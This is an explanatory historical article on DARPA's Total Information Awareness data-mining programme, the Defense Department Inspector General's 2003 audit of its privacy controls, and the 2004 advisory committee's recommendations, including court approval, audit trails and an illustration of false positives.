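# The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee and the Inspector General's Review of Total Information Awareness

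## Total Information Awareness and why it was reviewed, 2002 to 2003

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research programme that the U.S. Defense Department began in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to find terrorists by searching large collections of data for traces of their planning. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the department but does not operate it, ran the programme and renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May 2003. Critics feared TIA would search the everyday records of ordinary Americans, and Congress ended most of the programme in September 2003, while two official reviews of how it treated privacy were still under way. The department's Inspector General, its internal but independent auditor, published an audit in December 2003. The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, eight private citizens whom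 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld had appointed, completed its report in March 2004.

### What DARPA set out to build

DARPA created an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 to bring its existing counterterrorism software projects under one director and to start new ones. TIA was the project meant to combine the others. The Department of Defense Inspector General, in *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), sorted the technology into three areas. Language translation would let analysts search foreign speech and text quickly. Data search with pattern recognition would look for signs of terrorist activity in very large bodies of data, with privacy controls built in. Shared analysis tools would let people in different agencies work on the same problem. DARPA planned to build a prototype from all three and give it to other agencies to use.

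The search tools drew most of the controversy. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes how they were supposed to work. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine attacks on the United States and work out what preparation each would need and what transactions that would involve, such as airline tickets for a reconnaissance trip, fees for specialised training or purchases of bomb materials. Intelligence analysts would then look for these patterns of transactions in whatever databases their agencies could lawfully search. Other software would trace links from a match to further people and events. Analysts would write up competing explanations of what they had found, and officials would receive options while there was still time to act.

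The model case was the September 11 plot. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) recounts that the hijackers had trained to fly level but showed little interest in take-off or landing, bought one-way tickets late and in cash, and received foreign deposits in their bank accounts. None of these acts was unlawful by itself. Such a pattern is much easier to see once the plot is known. DARPA told Congress that only research could show whether software could pick such sparse evidence out of a mass of transactions without too many false alarms.

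By May 2003 DARPA had a test network running, with its main node at the Army Intelligence and Security Command. Nine agencies and commands had agreed to take part, including the National Security Agency and the CIA. They used it on live problems, including the analysis of data from detainees in Afghanistan. DARPA said that TIA's research and testing used only foreign intelligence and counterintelligence data that the government had already obtained lawfully, and synthetic data, meaning invented records of imaginary people and their transactions. DARPA had run only early tests of the search for terrorist patterns in transactions, all on synthetic records, and had no results to report.

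The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital-rights group, objected that TIA was nonetheless "experimenting with real data about real U.S. persons". In surveillance law, a U.S. person is a citizen or permanent resident, and intelligence agencies work under tighter rules when they handle information about one. EFF's claim is compatible with DARPA's account. DARPA's list of relevant laws includes the executive order that lets intelligence agencies keep some information about U.S. persons, so lawfully obtained intelligence may well have included data about Americans. EFF also challenged the budget. DARPA put TIA's cost at $53.8 million over three years, which covered only the work of joining the parts together. EFF counted the component programmes as well and arrived at about $140 million for fiscal year 2003 alone.

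The tools might later search records of transactions. John Poindexter, the retired admiral who headed the office, told a DARPA conference in August 2002 that the "transaction space" was one of the significant new data sources that needed to be mined. A DARPA description quoted by the National Research Council gives examples such as car rentals, purchases of airline tickets and chemicals, and applications for passports, visas, work permits and driving licences. Private companies held much of this data.

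### Two kinds of search, and the law on records

Cate (2008), in *Government Data Mining*, distinguishes subject-based from pattern-based searches. A subject-based search starts from a known person, as when police look for the driver of a particular car. A pattern-based search starts from a model of suspicious behaviour and looks for anyone who fits it, so it has to examine the records of a great many people who are not suspected of anything. Companies had long used pattern-based searches for marketing, but they were fairly new to government, and TIA's designers intended to use them.

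The Constitution did little to restrict Total Information Awareness. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but in *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information held by a third party, such as a bank. Under this third-party doctrine, the amendment generally does not protect the records that people leave with businesses. Cate argues that the ruling did far more damage in the 2000s than in 1976 because companies had begun to routinely record people's daily activities in digital form.

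Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on government requests for surveillance in national-security cases. Its members are federal judges, who sit in secret and normally hear only the government's side. The advisory committee later proposed a role for this court in supervising data mining.

### From outcry to defunding

The Defense Department's under secretary for acquisition and technology announced in November 2002 that DARPA had established TIA. He told the press that if the tools proved useful, they would go to the intelligence, counterintelligence and law enforcement communities. The Inspector General identified the prospect of police use as the greatest source of public concern. Critics also attacked Poindexter's past, since he had played a part in the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Stanley (2003) recalls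 in *Terrorist Information Awareness* that DARPA responded to the outcry by changing the programme's logo, putting more soothing graphics on its website and starting to deny the aims that had frightened people most.

Congress first intervened in February 2003 by adding the Wyden Amendment, named after Senator Ron Wyden, to a spending law (Public Law 108-7). According to the Inspector General's summary, the amendment withheld money until DARPA and the Pentagon could show that TIA did not violate privacy rights, and it limited the department's ability to use the system without prior approval from Congress. It also required DARPA to submit a report within 90 days, listing the laws that governed the information TIA would collect and assessing the program's likely effect on privacy and civil liberties.

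DARPA delivered its report to Congress on 20 May 2003 and used it to announce the program's new name, Terrorism Information Awareness. DARPA explained in a footnote that the old name had given some people the impression of a system for "developing dossiers" on citizens. Its main defence was that TIA would not change what data the government could lawfully see. It said the tools would leave data in existing databases and extract only what answered a defined query, and that no company would have to collect anything new.

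In the same document, DARPA conceded that TIA could remove the "practical obscurity" that scattered records have because assembling them takes so much labour. It was therefore researching controls such as automatic logs of who had looked at what, anonymised records, and "selective revelation", under which an analyst would need further permission to see further detail. DARPA recommended no change in the law, but given *Miller*, its promise to stay within existing law offered little protection. DARPA itself wrote that "few, if any, statutes flatly prohibit government access to information". Congress had mostly prescribed procedures for particular kinds of record.

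Congress ended the programme despite the report. In July the department cancelled FutureMAP, a component that would have used markets to predict events, after scrutiny from Congress and the public. Section 8131 of the defence spending law for 2004 (Public Law 108-87, signed on 30 September 2003) then barred spending on TIA under either name, on any successor and on the individual components. It made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" described in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy those tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not U.S. citizens. Surveillance law usually protects permanent residents as U.S. persons, but they are not citizens, so the exception as worded gave them less protection.

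According to the Inspector General, Congress directed DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office but let four research projects continue for foreign intelligence, three of them originally part of TIA. The National Research Council, relying on a 2006 investigation by the magazine *National Journal*, reports that much of the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, under new project names and often the same contracts. Work did stop on the "privacy appliance", a device that the PARC research centre was developing to control analysts' access to private data.

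### How the two reviews began

Both reviews began in the first months of the controversy. Senators Grassley, Hagel and Nelson had written to the Inspector General about TIA, and the auditors started work in January 2003. DARPA's director later said the senators were worried that the agency was developing a system for domestic law enforcement, which was outside its statutory duty. The auditors asked whether DARPA's development contracts included controls to keep the technology properly managed once it was in use, and concluded that DARPA should have studied the privacy effects earlier.

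Rumsfeld's department announced its own response on 7 February 2003, in the Department of Defense's *Total Information Awareness (TIA) Update* (2003). Senior officials would form an internal oversight board, and a committee of outsiders would advise the Secretary. The formal notice, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee* (2003), allowed for up to 14 members, eminent in constitutional law or in public policy on communication and information. Eight served:

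- Newton Minow, the chairman, had chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Kennedy.
- Floyd Abrams was a leading First Amendment lawyer.
- Zoë Baird was president of the Markle Foundation, which had its own task force on information sharing and privacy.
- Griffin Bell had been U.S. Attorney General and a federal appeals judge.
- Gerhard Casper, a law professor, was president emeritus of Stanford University.
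- William T. Coleman Jr. had been Secretary of Transportation under President Ford. (The February announcement described him as a software executive, apparently confusing two men of the same name.)
- Lloyd Cutler had been White House counsel to Presidents Carter and Clinton.
- John Marsh was a former congressman and Secretary of the Army.

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, served as the committee's reporter and helped draft its work. His later article explains the two kinds of search.

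The charter gave the committee four questions. Should the government pursue technology that may help identify terrorists before they act? What safeguards would ensure that its use accorded with U.S. law and "American values related to privacy"? Which public policy goals did TIA affect, and how could the department avoid frustrating them? And how should the government respect international and foreign law when it applied such technology to global databases? In August 2004 testimony, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Privacy and Civil Liberties in the Hands of the Government Post-September 11* (2005), Marsh argued that the phrase about values obliged the members to ask what the law on government use of personal information ought to be as well as what it was. This changed their job considerably because there was so little law on the subject.

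The committee called more than 60 witnesses from the Defense Department, other agencies, industry, universities and advocacy groups, according to Nextgov's *Defense committee urges data mining framework* (2004). Some sessions were partly closed; the Department of Defense's *Meeting of the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee* (2003) announced that most of one session in the summer of 2003 would be open to the public.

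Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) appeared before the committee on 19 June 2003 and urged it to recommend shutting TIA down. He did not trust DARPA's account of its own plans, which had changed several times. In May, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, had denied any plan to use transaction data held by private companies, although the agency's earlier charts listed many kinds of data that such companies held. Because DARPA would not be operating the system, Stanley wanted the committee to find out what the software could do, on the assumption that eager agents elsewhere would push it to its limits.

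Tether had also told Congress that TIA was not "data mining" in the statistical sense, since it would start from attack scenarios devised by experts and would not trawl data for unknown patterns. Stanley replied that the distinction did little to protect the people in the databases. If an analyst's scenario involved someone who had recently bought several garden hoses, the system would have to check everyone to find the matches, which he said amounted to the government secretly asking each person a question about their life. He argued that American law requires individual suspicion first. Tether's assurance that TIA would build no central database did not satisfy him, because a system that can query many databases at once looks exactly like a single database to its user. He also thought anonymising the records would not solve the problem, since people who know that a machine may be watching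 will behave as if it is.

DARPA and the ACLU disagreed most basically about whether a search intrudes on someone whose record a computer checks and passes over. DARPA's assurance that the tools would extract only what answered a query is persuasive if the harm begins when an official sees the record, but Stanley thought it began when the computer checked it. His argument that TIA would probably not work was less well supported. He cited doubts from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, and from the head of a CIA-backed investment fund, but these were expert opinions, and neither side yet had results from tests on transaction data that could settle the question.

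The defunding in September left both reviews without most of their original subject. The auditors finished theirs, reasoning that the department might pursue similar technology again. In Government Executive's *Data-mining advisory group at Defense may continue work* (2003), Minow was already asking about reports that some TIA functions would pass to the Army's intelligence command, and he understood the committee's charge to extend "beyond TIA". Rumsfeld told the members to continue their hearings and report on privacy and data mining. By November they had decided that they could no longer limit themselves to one programme, which Marsh called "just the tip of the iceberg", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon panelists want to study entire privacy 'iceberg'* (2003).

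## The Inspector General's audit, December 2003

The Department of Defense Inspector General published audit D-2004-033 on 12 December 2003, ten weeks after Congress had cut off most of the programme's money. The auditors examined only the controls in DARPA's development contracts, while the advisory committee was widening its inquiry.

### What the auditors examined and found

The auditors worked from January to October 2003. They visited DARPA's headquarters and interviewed staff of the Information Awareness Office and the contracts office. They also spoke to officials elsewhere in the department who dealt with privacy, homeland defence, intelligence oversight, legal advice and acquisition. They read DARPA's call for proposals, three development contracts and one "other transaction agreement", a type of deal outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. To see what DARPA was doing about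 privacy, they read the statements of work for four further projects on safeguards. They do not report testing the software or inspecting the data that analysts were running through it.

They concluded that TIA could prove valuable against terrorism, but that DARPA "could have better addressed the sensitivity of the technology". Doing so would have reduced the chance of government abuse and made it easier for other agencies to adopt the tools. The auditors gave four causes:

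- DARPA did not carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of what personal data a system will use, the risks and the protections.
- The Under Secretary for acquisition, Edward Aldridge, at first exercised little oversight. He approved the programme without making DARPA bring in the department's policy, privacy and legal experts.
- DARPA, staffed mainly by engineers, habitually developed technology without working out the rules and legal questions that would come with its use.
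- DARPA held that privacy in later use was not its responsibility, because its own experiments used only synthetic data or intelligence from normal channels.

They warned that the department might waste money on systems that it could not deploy, or could deploy only after costly revision. That argument holds even if the public's fears about TIA were exaggerated.

The contracts support the auditors' findings. The three contracts and one other transaction agreement covered prototype systems, red-team experiments, early warning and the interface for joining the components. None of the three contracts required the contractor to deliver anything on privacy. The other transaction agreement included one such item, a subcontractor's "Privacy Protection for Integrated Intelligence Operations". DARPA also left out the standard clauses that bind contractors to the Privacy Act of 1974, the main law on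 how federal agencies handle personal records. Its officials said the clauses were unnecessary because the data was either synthetic or lawfully obtained. The auditors did not accuse them of breaking the procurement rules, but the officials' explanation covered only the data used in tests, while the audit was about what would happen after testing.

### The safeguards DARPA did fund

DARPA was paying for privacy research outside those contracts. The chief project was Genisys Privacy Protection, with projected funding of $13.8 million for fiscal years 2003 to 2005. Its main contractor was PARC, the research centre developing the "privacy appliance". PARC received $3.5 million, according to Route Fifty's *Privacy enforcement tool could become a TIA boon* (2003).

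DARPA told Congress that the appliance would be a tamper-resistant combination of hardware and software on top of a database. It would enforce the controls that DARPA was researching: anonymised records, selective revelation and permanent logs. Each analyst's access would depend on rules for their role. More sensitive details would stay hidden unless a pattern matched and someone with authority approved. Other software would search the logs for signs of abuse.

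The difficult part was what engineers call inference control. A home district, an age and an employer may each match thousands of people but together match only one, so removing names does not keep a record anonymous for long. PARC planned to track what each analyst had received and, past a "knowledge threshold," to withhold further data until the analyst justified a request for it. InformationWeek's *Putting Controls On Fed's Automated Intelligence Gathering* reported that the appliance would also make it harder to narrow a query to a handful of people. In theory, officials would need the equivalent of a search warrant to obtain names. DARPA conceded that inference was a hard technical problem because an analyst can combine facts in endless ways.

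Who would control the device was not settled. DARPA wrote of "some appropriate oversight authority". After eWeek's *Privacy Appliance is Anything But* (2003) attacked the appliance as a tool for "fishing expeditions", PARC replied in eWeek that the companies holding the data should own the appliance, operate it and decide what access, if any, the government got. A bank running the appliance could refuse a search, but under DARPA's version the bank's customers would depend for protection on an official body that nobody had yet named.

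Development of the privacy safeguards also lagged behind that of the search tools. DARPA scheduled the software for detecting privacy violations for late in fiscal year 2006, but analysts on the test network were already using some of the search tools on foreign intelligence. EFF's *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness* (2003) complained that DARPA had given no information about how well the protections would work in a large system. The 2003 budget for the protections was $3.9 million, less than 3% of the $140 million that EFF counted for TIA and its components that year.

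DARPA's other projects were studies and advice. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was looking for forms of oversight that might permit some pattern-based searches. The Potomac Institute was reviewing which databases would be useful and whether the government could properly use them, and the Arlington Institute was advising on the public's concerns. A study DARPA commissioned in 2002 had concluded that technology existed to log access, hide identities and isolate databases. The auditors judged these projects less comprehensive than a privacy impact assessment. As the auditors describe them, none of the projects required DARPA to document in one place which data TIA would use, what could go wrong and who would be responsible.

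### What an assessment contains, and whether the law required one

The auditors listed five things that an assessment of such technology should do at a minimum:

- identify any information that could be traced to a person;
- document how the agency collects, uses, discloses and destroys it;
- assess the risks to privacy and the options for reducing them;
- make clear who is accountable for privacy within the programme;
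- set up a consistent procedure for checking technical and legal compliance.

Even the first item would have helped the department in public. At the press conference transcribed in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2002), Aldridge said the project used some real data, insisted that there were "no privacy issues", and then admitted he did not know exactly what the real data was.

The auditors pointed to the Internal Revenue Service, which already used the method. Its system owners and developers complete an assessment together while designing a system, and a privacy advocate has to approve it. The government's council of chief information officers had endorsed that procedure as a model.

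The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before developing or buying technology that handles identifiable information about the public. A chief information officer or equivalent reviews the assessment, and the agency publishes it where practicable. TIA's experiments fell outside the requirement because the Act exempts national security systems, including those used for intelligence activities, and because synthetic records don't identify real people. The auditors accepted that the law had not required DARPA to make an assessment.

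The auditors made a mistake about the Act, however. They wrote that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, was responsible for guidance on what an assessment must contain and that this guidance "has not been disseminated". OMB's director, Joshua Bolten, had already sent it to the heads of all departments on 26 September 2003 as memorandum M-03-22, *Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act of 2002* (Bolten 2003). OMB announced it to the press four days later in *Bush Administration Ramps Up Federal E-Disclosure Requirements* (2003). The President signed the law defunding TIA that same day, and the auditors cite that law, so they had updated their text to reflect it but had missed the guidance.

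The error does not change the legal position, because the memorandum repeats the exemption for national security systems. It matters more for the department's defence. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering, who answered the audit for the Under Secretary, said that DARPA had lacked guidance and had therefore relied on restricted data, review boards and research into safeguards. That is accurate for nearly all of the time TIA existed, since the guidance came only four days before it ended. But the excuse is still weak, because the tax service's model was available throughout and the Act had listed the subjects of an assessment since December 2002.

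Bolten's memorandum also supports the auditors on timing. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering argued that assessments should deal with specific uses and come before a tool goes into operation. For systems the Act does cover, Bolten told agencies to start an assessment when they begin development, cover what they know at that stage, and update it if necessary before deployment.

### The argument over police use

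Tether, DARPA's director, objected that the auditors had not addressed the senators' main worry. He thought they should have stated outright that DARPA was not developing a system for domestic law enforcement. DARPA had acknowledged that the police could use TIA, but he said that Congress and other authorities would first have to approve that use, and that the police agency would then have to conduct its own privacy impact assessment.

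In response, the auditors quoted Aldridge's November 2002 statement to the press and the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense, who had testified at his confirmation hearing that the technology would "migrate from DARPA out into the civilian law enforcement community". They also reproduced a chart of the "TIA vision" that showed law enforcement as one group of users and the Defense Department and foreign intelligence as the other.

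According to Government Executive's *FBI, Defense in talks about controversial surveillance technology* (2003), the Inspector General told Senator Grassley in January 2003 that the FBI was working on a memorandum of understanding with DARPA for possible experiments. The FBI admitted discussing technology but denied that any such memorandum was being prepared. In December the auditors wrote only that DARPA had discussed participation with the FBI and other civilian agencies and had no formal agreement with any of them.

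DARPA was right about who would run the system. Aldridge had called it "absurd" to think that the agency was trying to become another police force, and the auditors never suggested that it was. But the auditors have a much stronger case about the technology's purpose. Officials had twice said the plan was to hand it over to law enforcement, so Tether's proposed statement would have been true only in the sense that DARPA was not building TIA for the police alone.

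Tether was also right that DARPA had no legal duty to make an assessment, and he had some reason to ask for plainer wording. The auditors wrote that an assessment "was not required" and, in the next sentence, that one "should have been performed". They meant that an assessment would have been prudent, and their case for that was persuasive. DARPA planned to leave individual components with their users as each proved valuable, years before the full prototype was due in 2007. Development and deployment would therefore overlap, and if DARPA put off considering privacy until deployment, it could easily find that some of its tools were already in use.

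Tether's complaint about the senators also has some merit. Grassley had asked for controls to limit TIA to foreign intelligence and keep it away from Americans and domestic crime. In January 2003 he proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003), that would have written such controls into every TIA contract. The auditors do not say in the body of their report whether any of the contracts they read contained such a limit.

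### The recommendations and the reply

The auditors recommended that the Under Secretary, working with DARPA's director, take two steps. The first was to perform a privacy impact assessment before research on "TIA type technology" continued. The second was to appoint a privacy ombudsman, or an equivalent official, specifically for such technology. The ombudsman would consult the department's lawyers, assess each technology's effect on privacy and check that existing law authorised any collection or disclosure of personal information. The ombudsman would also make sure that safeguards stayed in place when DARPA passed a tool to another agency. The advisory committee later proposed a privacy officer as well.

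The Director of Defense Research and Engineering agreed to both recommendations, but his comment on the first substantially weakened it. The auditors had asked for a formal assessment before research continued. He said that the department's internal oversight board and the outside advisory committee were "equivalent processes" to assessments during research, and that formal assessments should come before operational use. The auditors nevertheless accepted his answer as satisfying the intent of the recommendation.

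They should have pressed him. Bolten's memorandum excuses an agency that has already made a similar evaluation, so the idea of an equivalent is reasonable. But it also requires a reviewer other than the official procuring the system, and the Under Secretary, whose office had approved TIA, chaired the internal board. The advisory committee was independent, but it could only advise and had not yet reported.

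The auditors found no privacy violation. The department wanted them to state that TIA had not violated U.S. privacy policies, but they replied only that their report "does not assert or conclude" that any violation had occurred. Secrecy News (2003) observed that the Inspector General did not dispute DARPA's assurance on this point. Interviews and contracts would probably not have supported a stronger statement, because a violation would most likely have appeared in how analysts handled the data.

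Privacy advocates were fairly pleased. In Government Executive's *Pentagon failed to study privacy issues in data-mining effort, IG says* (2004), Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists called the audit "a gentle rebuke" and thought it was appropriate. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected the committee's report to be more significant.

The law professor Anita Ramasastry (2004), in *The Safeguards Needed for Government Data Mining*, welcomed the audit but said assessments should cover much more than the auditors' list. She wanted agencies to weigh how much each kind of sensitive data, such as medical records, added to the chance of catching a terrorist. They would also consider whether a search flagged too many innocent people, and whether a narrower, more accurate system would be better. She also wanted people to be able to correct errors, clear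 their names, and take legal action if a violation harmed them.

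## The advisory committee's findings and twelve recommendations, March 2004

The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee's *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004) is dated March 2004, three months after the audit, though the press did not report on it until May. The audit had covered only DARPA's contracts. The committee assessed TIA fairly briefly and focused mostly on the broader question of what rules the government should follow when it searches databases about its own people.

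### What the committee concluded

The committee called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends". It blamed the programme's "perceived insensitivity" to privacy, the way DARPA had presented it to the public, and DARPA's unclear and inconsistent descriptions of it. These faults lay mostly in how the programme was handled rather than in its design. DARPA had "stumbled badly" and lost credibility with Congress and the public, but the members still valued its research and hoped it would recover quickly. Marsh later told Congress that he regretted the defunding because it stopped DARPA's research on protecting privacy as well as on data mining.

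The members unanimously agreed that the United States should use data mining for national security. They called it "a vital tool in the fight against terrorism" and thought it could be less intrusive than some other precautions, such as Marsh's examples of luggage searches, surveillance cameras and identity checks. They saw a danger when the government examined identifiable records of people who had done nothing suspicious. Without "an adequate predicate", meaning a sufficient reason established beforehand, such searches risked becoming a modern version of the general searches that the Bill of Rights was meant to prevent. British officials had conducted general searches in the American colonies under warrants that named no suspect.

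Stanley of the ACLU had told the committee that the government must suspect an individual before it searches. The committee proposed less strict rules, which would let an agency search the records of people it did not suspect if a senior official had justified the search in writing and, where the records identified Americans, a judge had approved it.

Existing law did not provide such rules. In his prepared statement to the House Judiciary Committee, Marsh said that a record's protection depended on whether the person was a U.S. citizen, where the search took place, whether anyone had ever disclosed the information to a third party, and why the government wanted it. The committee thought this outdated system left people's privacy exposed while also slowing useful projects and discouraging agencies from sharing data.

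### How widespread data mining was

TIA was only one of many programmes that used personal information in this way. The committee's own list included:

- Defense Department projects to identify people who threatened U.S. forces abroad;
- a research centre based in the National Security Agency;
- an airline passenger screening system at the Department of Homeland Security;
- the Treasury's network for investigating financial crime;
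- MATRIX, which linked police records in several states with other government and commercial databases.

Congress had even ordered the Department of Homeland Security to use data mining, in the law that created it.

GAO's *Data Mining* (2004), published after the committee had finished, gives a better idea of the scale of federal data mining. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 128 federal departments and agencies. Fifty-two of them reported 199 data mining efforts, of which 131 were already operating and 68 were planned.

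| Source of the data | Efforts | Efforts using personal information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sources | 199 | 122 |
| Private companies | 54 | 36 |
| Other federal agencies | 77 | 46 |

(Marsh garbled these results at the hearing, where he spoke of 88 agencies engaged in data mining. According to his written statement, 88 was the number of efforts using personal information that were already running.)

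The survey supports the committee's view that data mining was common, but most of it had little to do with terrorism. The largest group, 65 efforts, aimed to improve services or performance; the Navy, for instance, was analysing orders for ship parts. Only 14 efforts dealt with intelligence and terrorism, five of them in the Defense Department. One of the five, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, searched intelligence and internet sources for foreign terrorists and for U.S. citizens connected to foreign terrorism.

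The figure of fourteen is almost certainly too low. Seven agencies did not respond, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Army, all of which had taken part in TIA's test network. DARPA responded but reported no operating or planned data mining. Cate adds that the survey missed many government programmes that were running at the time.

### A broad definition with exemptions

GAO defined data mining as the use of statistical analysis, modelling and similar techniques to find hidden patterns and predict results. The committee defined it far more broadly, as "searches of one or more electronic databases of information concerning U.S. persons", by the government or on its behalf. That definition covers an official who looks up one named person as well as one who runs a model of terrorist behaviour over millions of records.

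Cate, who had been the committee's reporter, later defended a broad definition because the two kinds of search overlap. An investigation may start with one known suspect and spread to people with ever more tenuous and apparently innocent connections. By then it selects people much as a pattern-based search does. He also preferred a few broad rules to many narrow ones.

A rule meant for mass searches could obstruct ordinary police work, so the committee included exemptions. Route Fifty's *DOD panel calls for regulatory framework* (2004) lists searches that focus on specific suspects, searches concerning federal employees, and lawful foreign intelligence activity. The first exemption rests on particularized suspicion, the legal term for a reason to suspect a specific person. An example is checking a passenger list for a known terrorist. The committee also recommended lighter rules for publicly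 available data.

The new rules would therefore have applied mainly to pattern-based searches of non-public records about Americans, the use of TIA that people had feared most. But the foreign intelligence exemption might prove large. DARPA had said analysts on its test network were working with foreign intelligence, so much of what they did with the tools in 2003 could have been exempt.

### The written finding

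For searches that were not exempt, the head of the agency would first have to authorise the data mining in writing. Marsh explained that the committee wanted a conscious decision by someone senior, in almost every case an official whom the Senate had confirmed. The written finding would have to cover ten points:

1. the purposes for which the agency may use the system;
2. why it needs the data for those purposes;
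3. the specific uses it will make of the data;
4. whether the data is suitable, given why someone originally collected it, how old it is, and how its holders have stored and protected it;
5. whether equally effective but less intrusive methods are unavailable in practice, or already in use;
6. what will happen to the people whom the search identifies, such as further investigation or extra checks before a flight;
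7. whether tests or other evidence have satisfied the agency head that the system is effective and appropriate;
8. whether the system complies with the other rules;
9. whether the rate of false positives, innocent people wrongly flagged, is acceptable in view of the search's purpose, the harm to those flagged and the likelihood of further investigation;
10. how the agency will deal with false positives, including by correcting wrong information, undoing the effects quickly and telling the developers so that they can improve the system.

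The committee's ten points are much more demanding than the privacy impact assessment that the Inspector General wanted. The auditors' five items covered how an agency handles personal data and who answers for it. The committee also required evidence that the search would work and a judgement on whether the results justified the intrusion, both of which Ramasastry had asked for. But the ten points do not give a wrongly flagged person the right to sue, which she had also wanted. The agency head decides what counts as effective or acceptable, so an official eager to start a programme would be judging its merits.

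### Technical rules and outside data

The committee set five technical requirements. DARPA had been researching several of them for TIA, but the committee would have made them conditions of use:

- **Data minimization.** The agency should access, share and keep the least data consistent with its purpose. Marsh pointed out that this would also stop irrelevant material from overwhelming analysts.
- **Anonymization.** Whenever practicable, the agency should search records from which someone has removed, encrypted or otherwise obscured names, addresses, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers and similar identifiers.
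- **Audit trail.** The system should keep a permanent, tamper-resistant record of who accessed data and when.
- **Security and access.** Only people with a legitimate need should have access, under controls that reflect how sensitive the data is.
- **Training.** Everyone who develops or uses the system should learn how to use it properly and which laws apply.

The anonymization rule does not solve the inference problem that PARC had been working on. The committee's examples of identifying information were items that identify someone directly. An agency could remove all of them and still hold records that an analyst could trace to individuals.

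The committee wanted special protection for data that came from companies or other government agencies. Part of its concern, according to the fourth point of its written finding, was that a company may have collected a record for billing years earlier, with no expectation that anyone would use it to judge whether a customer was dangerous. The Markle Foundation's task force had already published more detailed proposals, which Stevens (2004) summarises for Congress in *Privacy*. The task force strongly preferred to leave private-sector data with the companies that held it. If the government had a compelling need to keep some, the task force suggested that officials give a formal written justification and strictly limit who could see the data and for what purpose.

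### Court approval and audits

Marsh called the proposals for accountability outside the agency the committee's "strongest—and most controversial". The most important would require an agency to obtain court approval before mining personally identifiable information about U.S. persons. An agency searching anonymized records could wait to seek approval until it needed to identify someone. The committee was asking for considerably more than the Constitution required, because under the Supreme Court's third-party doctrine, records held by businesses generally needed no such approval.

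The committee chose the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court because it could act quickly and in secret. Marsh said the choice of court mattered much less than having an independent judge, especially since the public would often be unable to learn about the searches. To avoid delays, the committee proposed that a court could approve either a single search or an entire data mining programme, and that in an emergency the agency could search first and seek approval afterwards. Two members, Floyd Abrams and William Coleman, added separate statements to the report.

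A judge approving a search of one person's records can examine the evidence against that person, but for a programme that covers millions there is no such evidence. The judge would have to assess the method itself, including how often it is wrong, so the quality of the agency's written finding would matter a great deal.

The committee recommended regular audits of all data mining programmes, using their audit trails. A court order would not exempt an agency from later inspection.

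### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a Defense Department agency wants to buy travel bookings and card payments covering 200 million people in the United States. It hopes to find anyone who, within two months, bought certain chemicals, rented a storage unit and booked a one-way flight. None of the exemptions applies, because the agency has no particular suspect, most of the people are U.S. persons, and the records are for sale but not open to the public.

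The agency head begins with the written finding. The purpose is easy to state, but the data may not suit it, because the person who paid for a ticket may not be the one who flew. The agency head must explain why asking chemical suppliers to report odd purchases would not be enough. The finding must also state what will happen to anyone the search flags. In this case, an analyst will examine the person's records, but nobody will miss a flight because of the search alone.

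False positives are the hardest problem. Assume 2,000 of the 200 million are planning attacks, and the software catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real targets | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 199,998,000 | 199,998 | 199,798,002 |

The software flags about 202,000 people, and only about 1% of them are plotters. The test is very accurate, but innocent people outnumber plotters by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate means that most of the people flagged are innocent. For half of the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000. If there were 20 plotters instead of 2,000, about one flagged person in 10,000 would be a plotter.

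This arithmetic matters most for the ninth point, the acceptable rate of false positives, and for the tenth, because the agency would need a way to clear some 200,000 people. The ninth point is also ambiguous. "Rate of false positives" could mean the share of innocent people whom the software flags, which is 0.1% here, or the share of flagged people who are innocent, which is 99%. An agency head could truthfully report the first figure and make the system sound almost perfect, so a judge would need to see both.

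Suppose the agency head accepts the rate because analysts will see no names at this stage. The seller replaces names, addresses and card numbers with codes, and supplies only the details that the search needs. The software returns 202,000 codes. Analysts then apply a second test, such as recent payments from abroad. If this test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 1,960 targets and 200 other people remain, so roughly nine in ten are targets. Real tests would seldom be so independent, since a chemistry teacher moving to a job overseas, for example, might easily meet both.

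The agency now asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order to identify the remaining 2,160 people. If it planned to repeat the search every month, it could ask the court to approve the whole programme. If one record suggested an attack the next day, analysts could identify that person at once and the agency could seek approval afterwards. Auditors would later check the access log to see whether anyone had looked up people the order did not cover.

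### The remaining recommendations

Seven of the twelve recommendations concerned the Defense Department. One stated a general duty to protect the privacy of U.S. persons when mining data, and another set out all the rules, from the written finding to the audits. In the other five, the committee asked Rumsfeld to support research, appoint a policy-level privacy officer, bring in a panel of outside advisers, make sure oversight worked in practice, and build a "culture of sensitivity" to privacy.

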